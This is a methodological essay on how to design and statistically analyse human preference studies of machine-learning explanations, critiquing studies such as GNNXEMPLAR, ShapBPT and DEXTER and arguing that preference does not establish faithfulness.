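To learn why people prefer one explanation to another, researchers need to compare explanations that differ in only one respect. GNNXEMPLAR explains graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as research papers linked by citations. It finds representative nodes for each class and has a language model write rules that cover the nodes similar to them. Armgaan's team tested whether people prefer such a class-level explanation as text or as a drawing of part of the network. The usual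 text mentions words that appear in the papers, which a drawing can't easily show, so the team generated the study's texts without this information, and both versions described only the links. Sixty participants answered five questions each and chose the text in 200 of the 300 answers.

The two versions had similar content, so the result is about their format. It doesn't show that people prefer GNNXEMPLAR to other explanation methods, although the paper's abstract cites the study as evidence that GNNXEMPLAR outperforms them in human interpretability.

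### What participants see

Participants need to see the classifier's output, because the correct label may differ from it. Jeyakumar and colleagues showed the predicted class, whereas Prabhakaran and colleagues showed the correct one. If the classifier mislabelled a photograph and the maps explained that mistake, Prabhakaran and colleagues' participants would have judged the maps against a label the classifier never gave.

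Armgaan and colleagues trained a model to predict which users of a question-and-answer site will stay active. Inactive users are linked mainly to active ones, but GNNXEMPLAR's rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours are mostly inactive too. When the researchers drew the network with the model's predictions in place of the true labels, they found that the model had also labelled the neighbours inactive. The rule therefore described the model correctly, but a participant who saw only the true labels would have rejected it.

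Earlier tasks can also influence a vote. MorphoSHAP's participants tried to guess a photograph's class from one of the four maps just before choosing among all four, so they may have favoured the map they had already seen. The researchers used each method for five of a participant's twenty guesses to balance this effect across the methods.

Participants in the MorphoSHAP study saw only heat-maps, although the method can also name the shapes behind a prediction and summarise which shapes support a class. Their votes therefore provide no evidence about the class-level summaries.

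### Who takes part

Some explanations are meant for people who build or study models. For example, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) explains single neurons in a neural network with logical formulas such as "(cat and white) or dog". La Rosa and Gilpin judged that there were too few experts for a study of useful size, so they recruited crowd workers with proven experience of AI tasks. They excluded people with colour-vision deficiency because many of the formulas mentioned the colours of birds.

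| Study | Participants | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | 455 | Mechanical Turk, at $15 an hour |
| Carnemolla and colleagues (*DEXTER*) | 100 | Mechanical Turk, at $0.50 for about ten minutes |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | 100, less 3 excluded | Prolific, another crowdsourcing site |
| Baumhauer and colleagues | 62 | Unpaid volunteers with varied education |
| Armgaan and colleagues | 60 | People from computing or engineering who knew some machine learning |
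| Prabhakaran and colleagues | 43 | People from seven countries, with no entry requirements |

The pay in the *DEXTER* study works out at about $2.90 an hour, which gives workers a reason to hurry.

Making a task easier for laypeople can also change what they judge. Many ImageNet classes are obscure, so Prabhakaran and colleagues added a familiar category to each label, as in "Schipperke (Dog)". A participant who knows only that the animal is a dog will probably like a map that covers the dog, and might rank it above a map of the features that separate a schipperke from other breeds, even if those features decided the label.

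### Which inputs

Random sampling stops researchers from picking photographs that make their own method look good. The MorphoSHAP study used one random photograph from each of 150 ImageNet classes, and each participant saw 20 of the photographs. Baumhauer and colleagues also drew photographs at random, from collections of cats and dogs, dog breeds and bird species.

Every method should explain the same inputs. La Rosa and Gilpin took neurons in numerical order to avoid cherry-picking, but each method explained different neurons. If one method happened to get neurons that respond to something simple, its explanations could score higher for that reason alone.

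### Ranking, choosing and rating

Suppose a study compares four methods. The response format determines how much each screen reveals.

| Format | Task | Direct comparisons per screen | Chance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Put all four in order | 6 | First place 25% of the time |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two | 1 | 50% wins |
| Best-of-set | Pick the best of four | 3 | 25% of picks |
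| Separate rating | Score one explanation by itself | 0 | None |

A full ranking, which the *ShapBPT* study used, yields the most comparisons. It also takes the most effort, because participants must order even explanations they can barely tell apart. This is manageable with four heat-maps but tiring with four pages of text. A ranking doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place was large, or whether all four explanations were poor.

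Choosing between two explanations is easier than ranking several, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of methods. Four methods make 6 pairs, and six make 15. In the 2020 study, each participant answered 15 questions about photographs, using randomly drawn pairs, so each method appeared in about a third of the questions.

Researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Baumhauer's team included the answer "equally reasonable". Participants preferred the team's method to Grad-CAM, an earlier relative of Grad-CAM++, by 71% to 14%. They also preferred it to L2X-F, which always selects a fixed number of regions, by 53% to 22%, with 24% of the answers being ties. If the team had forced a choice and the undecided participants had split evenly, the second result would have been about 65% to 34%, and readers could not have told whether participants were indifferent or disagreed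 with each other.

Picking the best of a set is quick, but similar methods can split the vote. Suppose 100 people compare one map in a distinctive style, A, with two maps that look alike, B and C:

- 40 people put A first.
- 30 people put B first, C second and A last.
- 30 people put C first, B second and A last.

If 100 people each pick their favorite of three explanations, explanation A can win with 40 picks even though the other 60 people prefer both alternatives to it. A full ranking or pairwise choices would reveal this.

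Prabhakaran's team let participants pick one or two of the four maps, which reduces vote-splitting but makes the percentages harder to interpret. Each method would be chosen in 25% of trials if everyone picked one map at random, and in 50% if everyone picked two. Participants reportedly chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. These figures add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for second picks or for the fourth method, PartitionSHAP. They may be shares of all picks rather than of trials, perhaps with two related methods counted together. The number of trials is also unclear, because the paper gives 976 but 43 participants with 20 photographs each would make 860. MorphoSHAP was clearly the favourite, but it is hard to say by how much.

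With separate ratings, participants see and rate one explanation at a time. Ratings can show that every method is bad, which a ranking can't. But people use scales differently, so a harsh rater who sees mostly one method will lower its average. Having each participant rate every method reduces this problem.

### Why one team rejected ranking

La Rosa and Gilpin first planned to have participants rank explanations of the same neuron. This would have shown directly which method people preferred, but they abandoned the plan because it would have put one rival method at an unfair disadvantage. That method needs pictures in which people have marked every object. No suitable markings existed for the photographs used to train their bird classifier, so they ran the method on pictures of rooms and streets instead. It produced labels such as "pool table", which would have made little sense beside photographs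 of birds. They thought showing two sets of pictures per question would confuse participants and make the survey inconsistent.

They therefore had participants judge each explanation alone, rating how many of its concepts met a criterion on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). One criterion was precision, or whether a concept was about as specific as the visible parts of the pictures. Another was relevance, or whether a concept helped to tell the classes apart. They also considered asking for an overall grade but expected people without research experience to interpret the scale too differently.

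| Method, for the bird classifier | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Objects marked by people (pictures of rooms and streets) | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Fixed list of concepts | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| La Rosa and Gilpin's method | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The fixed-list method included "bird" in every explanation, often as the only concept. It still scored almost as well on precision as the new method, even though many of the pictures showed only a head or a wing. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that "bird" looked fine to some participants because they never saw a more specific explanation. They also suggest that, because a single concept can only meet the criterion or fail it, participants had to choose between the ends of the scale and tended to be generous.

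A ranking would have put "bird" next to a more specific alternative. The study avoided ranking for fear of treating one method unfairly, but the resulting design was too lenient toward another. A compromise would be to rank the two methods that used the bird photographs and rate the third separately.

### Blinding, order and attention

Participants shouldn't know which method the researchers invented. Baumhauer's team called the two explanations "System A" and "System B" and randomised their positions. Participants can still see each method's style, though, and researchers can't hide a difference in format, such as a paragraph versus a drawing.

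The positions of the explanations should be random because some people habitually click on the same side. Suppose 20% of participants always choose the left-hand explanation and the rest have no preference. A method that is always on the left would win 60% of the votes, compared with 50% if positions were random. The order of the questions should vary too, so that participants don't always judge the same method at the end, when they are tired.

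The *DEXTER* study did not blind participants when it tested written reports on possible bias in a classifier's classes. Carnemolla and colleagues told participants whether the training data overrepresented men or women or had been balanced, then asked whether the report accurately identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The paper uses the word "ranked", but participants rated the reports from 1 to 5, with a mean of 4.01. All four reports came from DEXTER, so participants had none from another method to rank them against.

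Anyone who knows the answer in advance can search the report for it. The report on the biased classifier's younger class barely mentioned men, yet it received the highest average of the four reports, 4.20. Knowing about the training data also doesn't establish what the classifier learned, since a classifier can ignore a spurious cue. A blind version would show people the two reports on one age group and ask which describes the biased classifier, which they would get right half the time by guessing.

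Crowd workers may also answer without reading. In the 2020 study, the researchers removed people who finished too quickly to have read the questions. For every input, they also asked whether the participant agreed with the model's prediction, and they removed those who got 20% of these questions wrong. For heartbeats, which few people can classify, they supplied the true label and asked only whether the model was correct. These checks show that a person looked at the input and the label, but not that they looked at the explanations.

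La Rosa and Gilpin excluded three people who finished the survey in less than 10 minutes, when the median time was about 30 minutes. The *DEXTER* study required written justifications, which are a weaker filter now that workers can have a language model write them.

Repeating some questions later in the survey measures how stable the answers are. Suppose a participant has a firm preference on a share $s$ of pairwise questions and guesses on the rest. The expected agreement between first and second answers is

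$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

because two guesses match half the time. Agreement of 80% then implies firm preferences on only 60% of the questions. If the explanations also swap sides in the repeat, a person who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time. Repeats are especially useful when participants disagree with each other, as they often did in *CBX-Bench*, because they help to separate people with different tastes from people who are guessing.

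### Explanations that ought to lose

Another control is to include an explanation unrelated to the input. Baumhauer's team laid the map for one photograph over a different photograph and asked participants to compare it with the true map. They chose the true map 79% of the time and the random one 6%.

Ranking the method's map above a map from another photograph shows that participants were paying attention and that the method's maps depend on the photograph, but not that the maps are faithful. A program that outlined the animal in each picture without running the classifier would probably beat a map from another photograph just as easily.

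A faithful map could fail this control. If the toy classifier labels a duck on a lake "waterbird" because of the water, the faithful map highlights the lake. A random map, taken from another photograph, might highlight the duck instead, and participants who expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird might well choose it.

A harder control would show a map of the same photograph for a different classifier. Both maps would fit the picture, so participants could do well only if they knew something about how the first classifier behaves. For a class-level explanation, researchers could swap the descriptors of two classifiers trained on different data. Swapping descriptors between classes would make the task too easy, since anyone can guess that "lake" goes with waterbirds and "woods" with landbirds.

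Armgaan and colleagues used a milder check for whether participants chose text out of habit. For one of the five questions, they picked an explanation with a small, simple drawing. Text got 36 of the 60 votes on that question and between 38 and 43 on each of the others. The drop is in the expected direction but small. None of the five questions included a false explanation, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice one.

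### When the claim is about a class

Researchers can ask about a sample-level explanation using a single photograph, but one photograph can't settle a claim about a whole class. Suppose participants have to choose between "water" and "long bill" as explanations of the toy class "waterbird". They will choose "water" if they see a short-billed bird on water and "long bill" if they see a long-billed bird on land, so the result depends on which photograph they are shown.

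Participants in the GNNXEMPLAR study had a description of the dataset and the two explanations of a class. They were asked to consider whether each explanation would hold for all nodes of the class, but they could not check this without also seeing a varied set of nodes and the model's prediction for each.

For the toy class, a panel of 12 photographs with their scores might contain:

| Photograph | Number shown | Score | Label |
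|---|---|---|---|
| Water, short bill | 7 | 0.90 | Waterbird |
| Water, long bill | 2 | 0.99 | Waterbird |
| Land, long bill | 1 | 0.60 | Waterbird |
| Land, short bill | 2 | 0.05 | Landbird |

The ten waterbirds match the proportions in the class, so "water" fits nine of them and "long bill" fits three. The rejected photographs are needed because an explanation such as "has feathers" fits every member of the class and can fail only on pictures outside it.

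A small random sample can easily miss the waterbirds on land, so it is better to sample each kind of photograph on purpose and state how common it is. Without the frequencies, a panel in which half the waterbirds stood on land would make "water" look like a bad explanation. When researchers don't know the kinds in advance, they can sample across the whole range of scores, including inputs that only just received or missed the label.

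A few pairs of photographs that differ in only one feature would help participants discount features the photographs just happen to share, such as sunny weather. One pair might be a photograph that scores 0.90 and the same photograph with the water removed, which scores 0.05.

### Counting classes instead of images

In a class-level study, participants look at a dozen photographs and give one judgement about one class. More photographs make that judgement better informed but don't add to the number of classes sampled. Researchers therefore have to sample classes, and the number of classes limits how far the result generalises.

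The 300 votes in the GNNXEMPLAR study covered only five questions from three datasets, and the researchers chose at least one of those explanations for its simplicity. If the true share of people who prefer text varied between classes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average over five randomly drawn classes would have a standard error of $15/\sqrt{5}$, or about 7 points, even with unlimited participants. The *DEXTER* reports covered two age groups under two classifiers, so another hundred workers would have made the mean rating more precise but would not have shown how DEXTER does on other classes.

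Researchers should choose classes at random, or sample separately from classes known to depend on spurious cues and from the rest. A method that only returns the class name could do well on ordinary classes and fail on the ones an auditor cares about. If a method can give different answers each time it runs, as DEXTER did with "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, the study should include several runs per class, because a single run may be unusually good by chance.

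### Ranking across levels

Suppose participants see a photograph of the long-billed bird on land, with a heat-map that highlights its bill and a sentence saying that the classifier mostly responds to water. Both explanations are correct. Participants should prefer the heat-map if asked why this photograph got its label, and the sentence if asked how the classifier generally recognises waterbirds. If they are asked only which explanation is better, each participant has to choose between the sample level and the class level, and the result will depend on how many choose each.

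The images on the screen can also influence what participants think they are being asked. They are more likely to think the question is about one photograph if it is shown large, and about the class if they see a grid of photographs.

A fairer study would compare both kinds of explanation on the same question. To compare them as explanations of a class, researchers could show participants the panel of 12 photographs with either 12 heat-maps or one written summary. The heat-maps would then cover the exceptions too, but participants would have to find the pattern themselves. To compare them as explanations of one prediction, researchers would need the class-level method to indicate whether its claim applies to that photograph. "The classifier responds to water" doesn't explain the label of a bird on land, so researchers should record such cases separately instead of counting them as votes against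 the method.

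## Turning rankings into a result

Suppose ten people rank explanations from three methods, A, B and C, with rank 1 for the best. Seven choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, A, C and one chooses C, B, A. A seems to be the favourite, but with only ten people some of its lead could be luck.

### Mean ranks and the Friedman test

The usual summary is the mean rank. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank that person $i$ gives method $j$, and $n$ people take part, then

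$$\bar{R}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ij}$$

A's mean rank is $(7 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3)/10 = 1.4$, B's is 1.8 and C's is 2.8. The mean treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, which may not match how people feel about the explanations. It also hides disagreement. A method that everyone ranks second has a mean rank of 2, and so does one that half the people rank first and the other half last.

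The Friedman test measures how far the rank totals are from what random ranking would produce. With $m$ methods and rank totals $R_j = n\bar{R}_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12}{nm(m+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R_j - \frac{n(m+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example, the totals are 14, 18 and 28, and random ranking would give each method about 20. The statistic is therefore $0.1 \times (36 + 4 + 64) = 10.4$. If each person ranked the methods at random, with every order equally likely, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with $m - 1 = 2$ degrees of freedom, and the probability of a result at least this uneven (the p-value) would be about 0.006.

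The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) warn in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* that such approximations can be inaccurate in small samples. Ten people can rank three methods in $6^{10}$ ways, about 60 million, and computing the p-value exactly from all of them gives 0.0034. The exact p-value leads to the same conclusion here, but it might not for a result near the significance threshold.

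The test assumes that each person ranks every method and that different people's rankings are independent. It doesn't require the ranks within one person's list to be independent, and they can't be, since only one method can come first.

### Kendall's W

A small p-value doesn't show how much people agree. Kendall's $W$ does, by dividing the Friedman statistic by its largest possible value:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2_F}{n(m-1)}$$

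$W$ is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the mean ranks are equal. In the example it is $10.4/20 = 0.52$. The Spearman correlation between two people's rankings is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Its average over all pairs of people is $(nW - 1)/(n - 1)$, or 0.47 here.

A hundred people with a $W$ of only 0.052 would produce the same statistic of 10.4 and the same p-value. Papers should report both $W$ and the p-value, because in a large study, a preference can be highly significant even when participants agree only weakly.

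### Which methods differ

The Friedman test can show that the rankings aren't random, but not which methods differ. Researchers follow it with a test for each pair of methods. Testing three pairs at the 5% level could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 15%, so they correct the p-values. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of pairs, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

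A common follow-up, the mean-rank test, divides the gap between two mean ranks by its standard error under random ranking:

$$z = \frac{|\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B|}{\sqrt{m(m+1)/6n}}$$

The sign test uses only the number of people who prefer each of the two methods. If $\ell$ people prefer the less popular one, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\ell}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

(unless the vote is exactly even, when it is 1). On the ten rankings the two tests give different answers:

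| Pair | Votes | Mean-rank test, corrected p | Sign test, corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 to 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| A over C | 9 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| B over C | 9 to 1 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

Nine out of ten people preferred A to C, and nine out of ten preferred B to C. The mean-rank test still gives very different results for the two comparisons, because most people ranked B between A and C, which increased the difference between the mean ranks of A and C.

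Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, recommend abandoning the mean-rank test because its result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the study. They compared seven real classifiers on 54 datasets and tested one pair within each of the ten possible groups of four that included it. The test found a significant difference between the two in seven groups but not in the other three, although their accuracies never changed.

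They also describe how a researcher could benefit from this by accident. Suppose 20 people are evenly split between a new method, A, and a rival, B, and the researcher adds three weaker variants of A to the study. The ten people who prefer A rank it first, then its variants, then B. The other ten rank B first, then A, then the variants. A's mean rank is now 1.5 and B's is 3, a difference that is significant under the mean-rank test even after correction, although people are still evenly split between A and B.

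Benavoli and colleagues suggest the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. The Wilcoxon test also uses the size of each difference. It ranks the differences by size, adds up the ranks favouring each method, and takes the smaller total. It is usually more powerful than the sign test, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

The Wilcoxon test suits ratings better than rankings. In a ranking, the size of a difference is the number of places between two methods, so the other methods influence the result again. On the ten rankings, the smaller total is 6.5 for A against C and 4.5 for B against C, even though both votes were nine to one. The sign test avoids this but is less likely to detect a real difference.

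In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024), participants rated explanations from three methods from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The researchers used the Friedman test, then Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. LIME scored higher than Integrated Gradients on helpfulness (corrected p = 0.0493) and satisfaction (corrected p = 0.0519). They counted only the helpfulness result as significant, although the evidence for the two is almost equally strong.

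In the ten-person example, the overall result is significant, but no pair of methods differs significantly under the sign test. Eisinga and colleagues note that this can happen. It is reasonable to conclude that people didn't rank the three methods at random, that C's last place probably wasn't due to chance, and that the study was too small to confirm a difference between any two methods.

### Models of choice

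Instead of testing for differences, researchers can estimate how strongly people prefer each method. The Bradley-Terry model, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes, gives each method a positive number $w$, its worth, and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

Only the ratios matter, so the worths are usually scaled to add up to 1. The log-odds of preferring A to B are $\log w_A - \log w_B$. The standard model doesn't allow ties, but extensions do.

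If we split the ten rankings into 30 pairwise choices and fit the model to them, it predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 93% and B beats C 87%. The observed shares were 70%, 90% and 90%, so the fit is good. But the model treats the 30 choices as independent, and they are not, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

The Plackett-Luce model handles whole rankings. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe it as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best method, then the best of those left, and so on. For three methods,

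$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C}$$

where $\succ$ means "ranked above". With only two methods it reduces to Bradley-Terry. For the ten rankings the best-fitting worths are about 0.64 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.03 for C. The model then expects the order A, B, C from 59% of people, compared with the 70% observed.

Both models can combine data from people who each saw only some of the methods, which the Friedman test can't do. But they assume Luce's axiom, that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. This assumption can easily fail when explanations are similar. In the earlier vote-splitting example, the odds favoured A over B by 4 to 3 when the lookalike C was available, but B would have won by 60 to 40 without C.

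The estimates can also fail. Without the one person who ranked C first, C would have come last in every ranking, so its estimated worth would be zero and the log-odds infinite. Turner and colleagues avoid this by adding a few made-up comparisons with an imaginary item, which pulls all the worths slightly towards each other.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose four people rank the methods A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by seven votes to three, and B beats C by seven to three, but C beats A by six to four. Each method loses to another, so there is no overall winner in head-to-head votes.

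The mean ranks are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The Friedman statistic is $0.1 \times (1 + 0 + 1) = 0.2$, with a p-value of about 0.90, and $W$ is 0.01. Researchers who reported only these figures would probably conclude that people had no preference.

That would be a mistake, because the rankings don't look random. There are six possible orders, and these ten people used only three, all of which follow the same cycle in the same direction. If they had ranked at random, the probability that all ten would follow the same direction is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. This figure overstates the evidence, since we chose the pattern after seeing the data. The Friedman test doesn't detect this pattern because it uses only the rank totals.

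Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce can't represent a cycle either, because they give each method a single worth, which puts the methods in a single order. Fitted to these rankings, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but A won only 40% of the votes against C.

A study that compared only two of the methods would miss the cycle, and its winner would depend on which two the researchers picked. The table of pairwise votes is therefore worth printing next to the mean ranks. A cycle may mean that groups of participants have different tastes. For example, some may want sharp outlines while others want to see the background. Turner and colleagues' software can look for such groups by splitting participants by known characteristics and fitting separate worths to each group.

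### Several rankings from one person

Participants usually rank explanations for more than one image. One person's rankings tend to resemble each other, so they shouldn't be counted as separate observations. For example, someone who dislikes blurry heat-maps will rank them low on every image.

If each of the ten people in the first example gave the same ranking for four images, there would be 40 rankings. The Friedman statistic would rise from 10.4 to 41.6 and the p-value would fall to about one in a billion, although the study would still have only ten participants.

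Treating repeated rankings from the same person as independent can produce false results as well as exaggerated ones. Suppose 20 people each rank four methods on four images. Each person gives the same ranking every time, but that ranking is random, so no method is more popular than another. A Friedman test that treated all 80 rankings as independent would give a significant result about 58% of the time, not the intended 5%. Real people's rankings vary more from image to image, so the actual error rate would be between 5% and 58%.

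According to the R documentation, *friedman.test* requires exactly one observation for each combination of method and block. Here, each block is a person. If people rank the methods on several images, one solution is to average each person's ranks for each method over the images, rank the averages, and run one test on the resulting lists, one per person. Another is to fit a model with separate terms for people and images.

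### What the ShapBPT study tested

The *ShapBPT* study had this structure, with its 20 students all ranking heat-maps for the same four images: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. AA in the table is SHAP's own partition method, which divides images into rectangles.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
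| AA | 6% | 3.24 |

Grad-CAM and LIME have similar mean ranks, but people ranked Grad-CAM first more than three times as often. They disagreed more about Grad-CAM and mostly ranked LIME in the middle.

Rashid and colleagues report a Friedman statistic of 19.56 with a p-value of 0.0002, and describe the data as "80 independent judgments" for every method. These two statements are inconsistent. With 80 separate rankings and no ties, a mean rank of 1.79 for the winner would give a statistic of at least 32, even if the other three methods had equal mean ranks. The mean ranks in the table would give 51.0.

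The paper doesn't state what unit the test used. Using 20 blocks with the mean ranks in the table gives a statistic of 12.8, which is too low. The reported result can be reproduced by averaging each student's ranks over the four images and then ranking those averages. This gives mean ranks of 1.575 for ShapBPT, 2.55 for Grad-CAM, 2.525 for LIME and 3.35 for AA, and a statistic of 19.56 after correcting for six tied pairs. It also reproduces the three p-values from the paper's follow-up tests. This is a reconstruction, but so many matches are unlikely to be accidental. ShapBPT's *Experiments repository* lists the human study among its contents, so the original rankings may be available to check it.

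If the reconstruction is right, the test correctly treated the 20 students as the independent units, and "80 independent judgments" is a poor choice of words. $W$ would be $19.56/60 = 0.33$, a modest level of agreement.

Rashid and colleagues compared pairs of methods using the Nemenyi test, a version of the mean-rank test with its own correction for multiple comparisons. ShapBPT clearly beat AA, with a p-value of 0.00008. The p-values were 0.079 against Grad-CAM and 0.092 against LIME. They call these two differences "marginally significant" at a threshold of 0.10, but neither is significant at the 0.05 threshold they used for the Friedman test. In the abstract they nevertheless present the study as confirming that people prefer ShapBPT's explanations, though in the appendix they call it small and preliminary.

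### Few images or few classes

Averaging over images solves the problem of repeated rankings, but the number of images still limits how far the result generalises. In a class-level study, the number of classes imposes the same limit.

Suppose we count each image as one observation, won by whichever of two methods most participants prefer. A method that wins on all four images has a sign-test p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, however many participants there are. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six images, or eight with Holm's correction for all six pairs of four methods. The same minimums apply if each class is one observation.

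We can also see this from the standard error of the average difference in rank between two methods. If $n$ people each rank $k$ images,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_P$ is how much the preference varies between people, $\sigma_I$ how much it varies between images, and $\sigma_E$ the remaining variation. More people shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone. With $\sigma_P = \sigma_I = 0.5$ and $\sigma_E = 1$:

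| People | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.14 |

Using ten times as many images helps far more here than recruiting a hundred times as many people. If forty images are too many for one person to rank, different people can rank different images.

The formula also assumes that the images are a random sample of the ones the researchers care about. Eisinga and colleagues point out that using too few test cases, or choosing them non-randomly, tends to invalidate statistical inference in such comparisons. Readers can't detect either problem from the p-value.

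### What a significant result licenses

A significant Friedman test is evidence that people like the participants, answering the same question about the same items, don't rank the methods at random. In the *ShapBPT* study, the participants were graduate students with a technical background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of explanation methods. They judged which heat-map was most helpful for understanding the model's prediction on four photographs. Follow-up tests also showed that they preferred ShapBPT to AA. A claim about doctors, another question or photographs in general would need a study that sampled them, and a claim about accuracy would need evidence from the classifier.

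## Why preferring an explanation does not show that it is accurate

A preference study records how people respond to explanations, and usually nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Participants usually can't see what the classifier computes. They see an input, perhaps its label, and the explanations.
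2. They therefore judge an explanation by what they know about the class.
3. When a classifier uses a spurious cue, the accurate explanation names something that doesn't define the class, while an inaccurate one may name something that does.
4. The accurate explanation can therefore lose.

According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), readers find an explanation plausible if its steps fit what they already know about the correct steps, whether or not the model is right. People also respond to appearance, as the students who liked crisp heat-maps did, but crispness is no better than plausibility as a guide to what the classifier computes.

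Preferred explanations can be accurate for most classes, even though preference does not show that they are. Suppose a classifier uses the proper cue for 90 of its 100 classes and a spurious cue for the other 10, and participants always choose the explanation that names the proper cue. Their choices will be accurate for the 90 classes but wrong for the 10 that an auditor wants to find. The votes also add no information about the classifier, because anyone could have predicted them from an encyclopedia's descriptions of the classes.

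### Two classifiers, one screen

One classifier might respond only to water and another only to a long bill. Researchers might then show participants images of long-billed birds on water and short-billed birds on land, with the classifiers' scores.

| Photograph | On the screen | Water classifier | Bill classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, long bill | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Land, short bill | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
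| Water, short bill | No | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Land, long bill | No | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both classifiers give the same score to every photograph on the screen. If the researchers also show the same explanation for both, participants see exactly the same thing in each case. Writing $V$ for a participant's vote and $s$ for the screen,

$$P(V \mid s, \text{water classifier}) = P(V \mid s, \text{bill classifier})$$

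The explanation "long bill" is true of a classifier that relies on the bird's bill and false of one that relies on the water in the image, but people's ratings of the explanation can differ between the two classifiers only by chance. The same is true of a sample-level explanation, such as a heat-map that highlights the bill of one bird on water.

A preference study can rank an explanation method that ignores the classifier above one that explains it correctly. Suppose one classifier relies on water and another on long bills. One method correctly returns "water" for the first and "long bill" for the second, while another method returns "long bill" for both without running either classifier. If participants favour "long bill", the second method wins on the water classifier and ties on the bill classifier, so it ranks higher overall.

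Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. These two classifiers are consistent with that assumption because they make different predictions for the photographs that participants never see. One explanation is right for each classifier, but participants can't tell which one from what is on the screen.

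*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a real pair of classifiers like this. Both recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs, but one relied on a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. When the researchers edited out the watermark, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added a watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it predicted "horse". Heat-maps averaged over the whole class also differed between the two classifiers. The highlights were concentrated at the bottom of the picture and in the bottom left corner for the classifier that used the watermark, and near the centre for the other.

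According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the challenge that used these photographs nor its entrants noticed the watermarks for many years. If someone had asked them to choose between "copyright watermark" and "horse" as an explanation, most would probably have chosen "horse".

### The "space bar" class

UNBOX, which searches for words that give a class a high score, found a similar problem with the ImageNet class "space bar". A vision transformer responded to scenes of someone typing, whether or not the key was visible. In ResNet50, the class "snorkel" responded to water, waves and sea animals, and "daisy" to the vegetation behind the flower. Carnemolla and colleagues base these findings on a few generated pictures, with heat-maps and the highest-scoring words. Running the classifier on a photograph of a keyboard with its space bar removed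 would be a more direct test.

If the finding is right, "typing at a keyboard" is an accurate descriptor for this class, but participants who know what a space bar is would probably prefer the inaccurate descriptor "long key at the bottom of a keyboard".

The automatic score for label similarity, which compares a method's words with the class name, has the same defect. For the class "space bar", a program that returned the class name would get a perfect score without running the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues nevertheless call this comparison the most direct test of whether UNBOX has found what the classifier associates with a class.

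The UNBOX paper partly concedes this problem later, when it suggests that low similarity may indicate a real bias in the classifier and not a fault in UNBOX. If so, high similarity may equally mean that a method has missed a bias. This affects much of the paper's comparison, because half of its 30 classes came from a group that earlier researchers had marked as relying on spurious features. Reporting the two halves separately would have helped, since a good method should score lower on the spurious half.

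The paper also compares the descriptors with frequent words in captions of 100 training images per class. A descriptor such as "typing" could get credit if the training images show people typing. On ResNet50, CLIPDissect scored 0.73, UNBOX 0.63, DEXTER 0.49 and WWW 0.43. However, captions describe what the images contain, and a classifier may ignore most of that. The paper also lists human validation of the descriptors among its contributions, but its experiments section reports no study with people.

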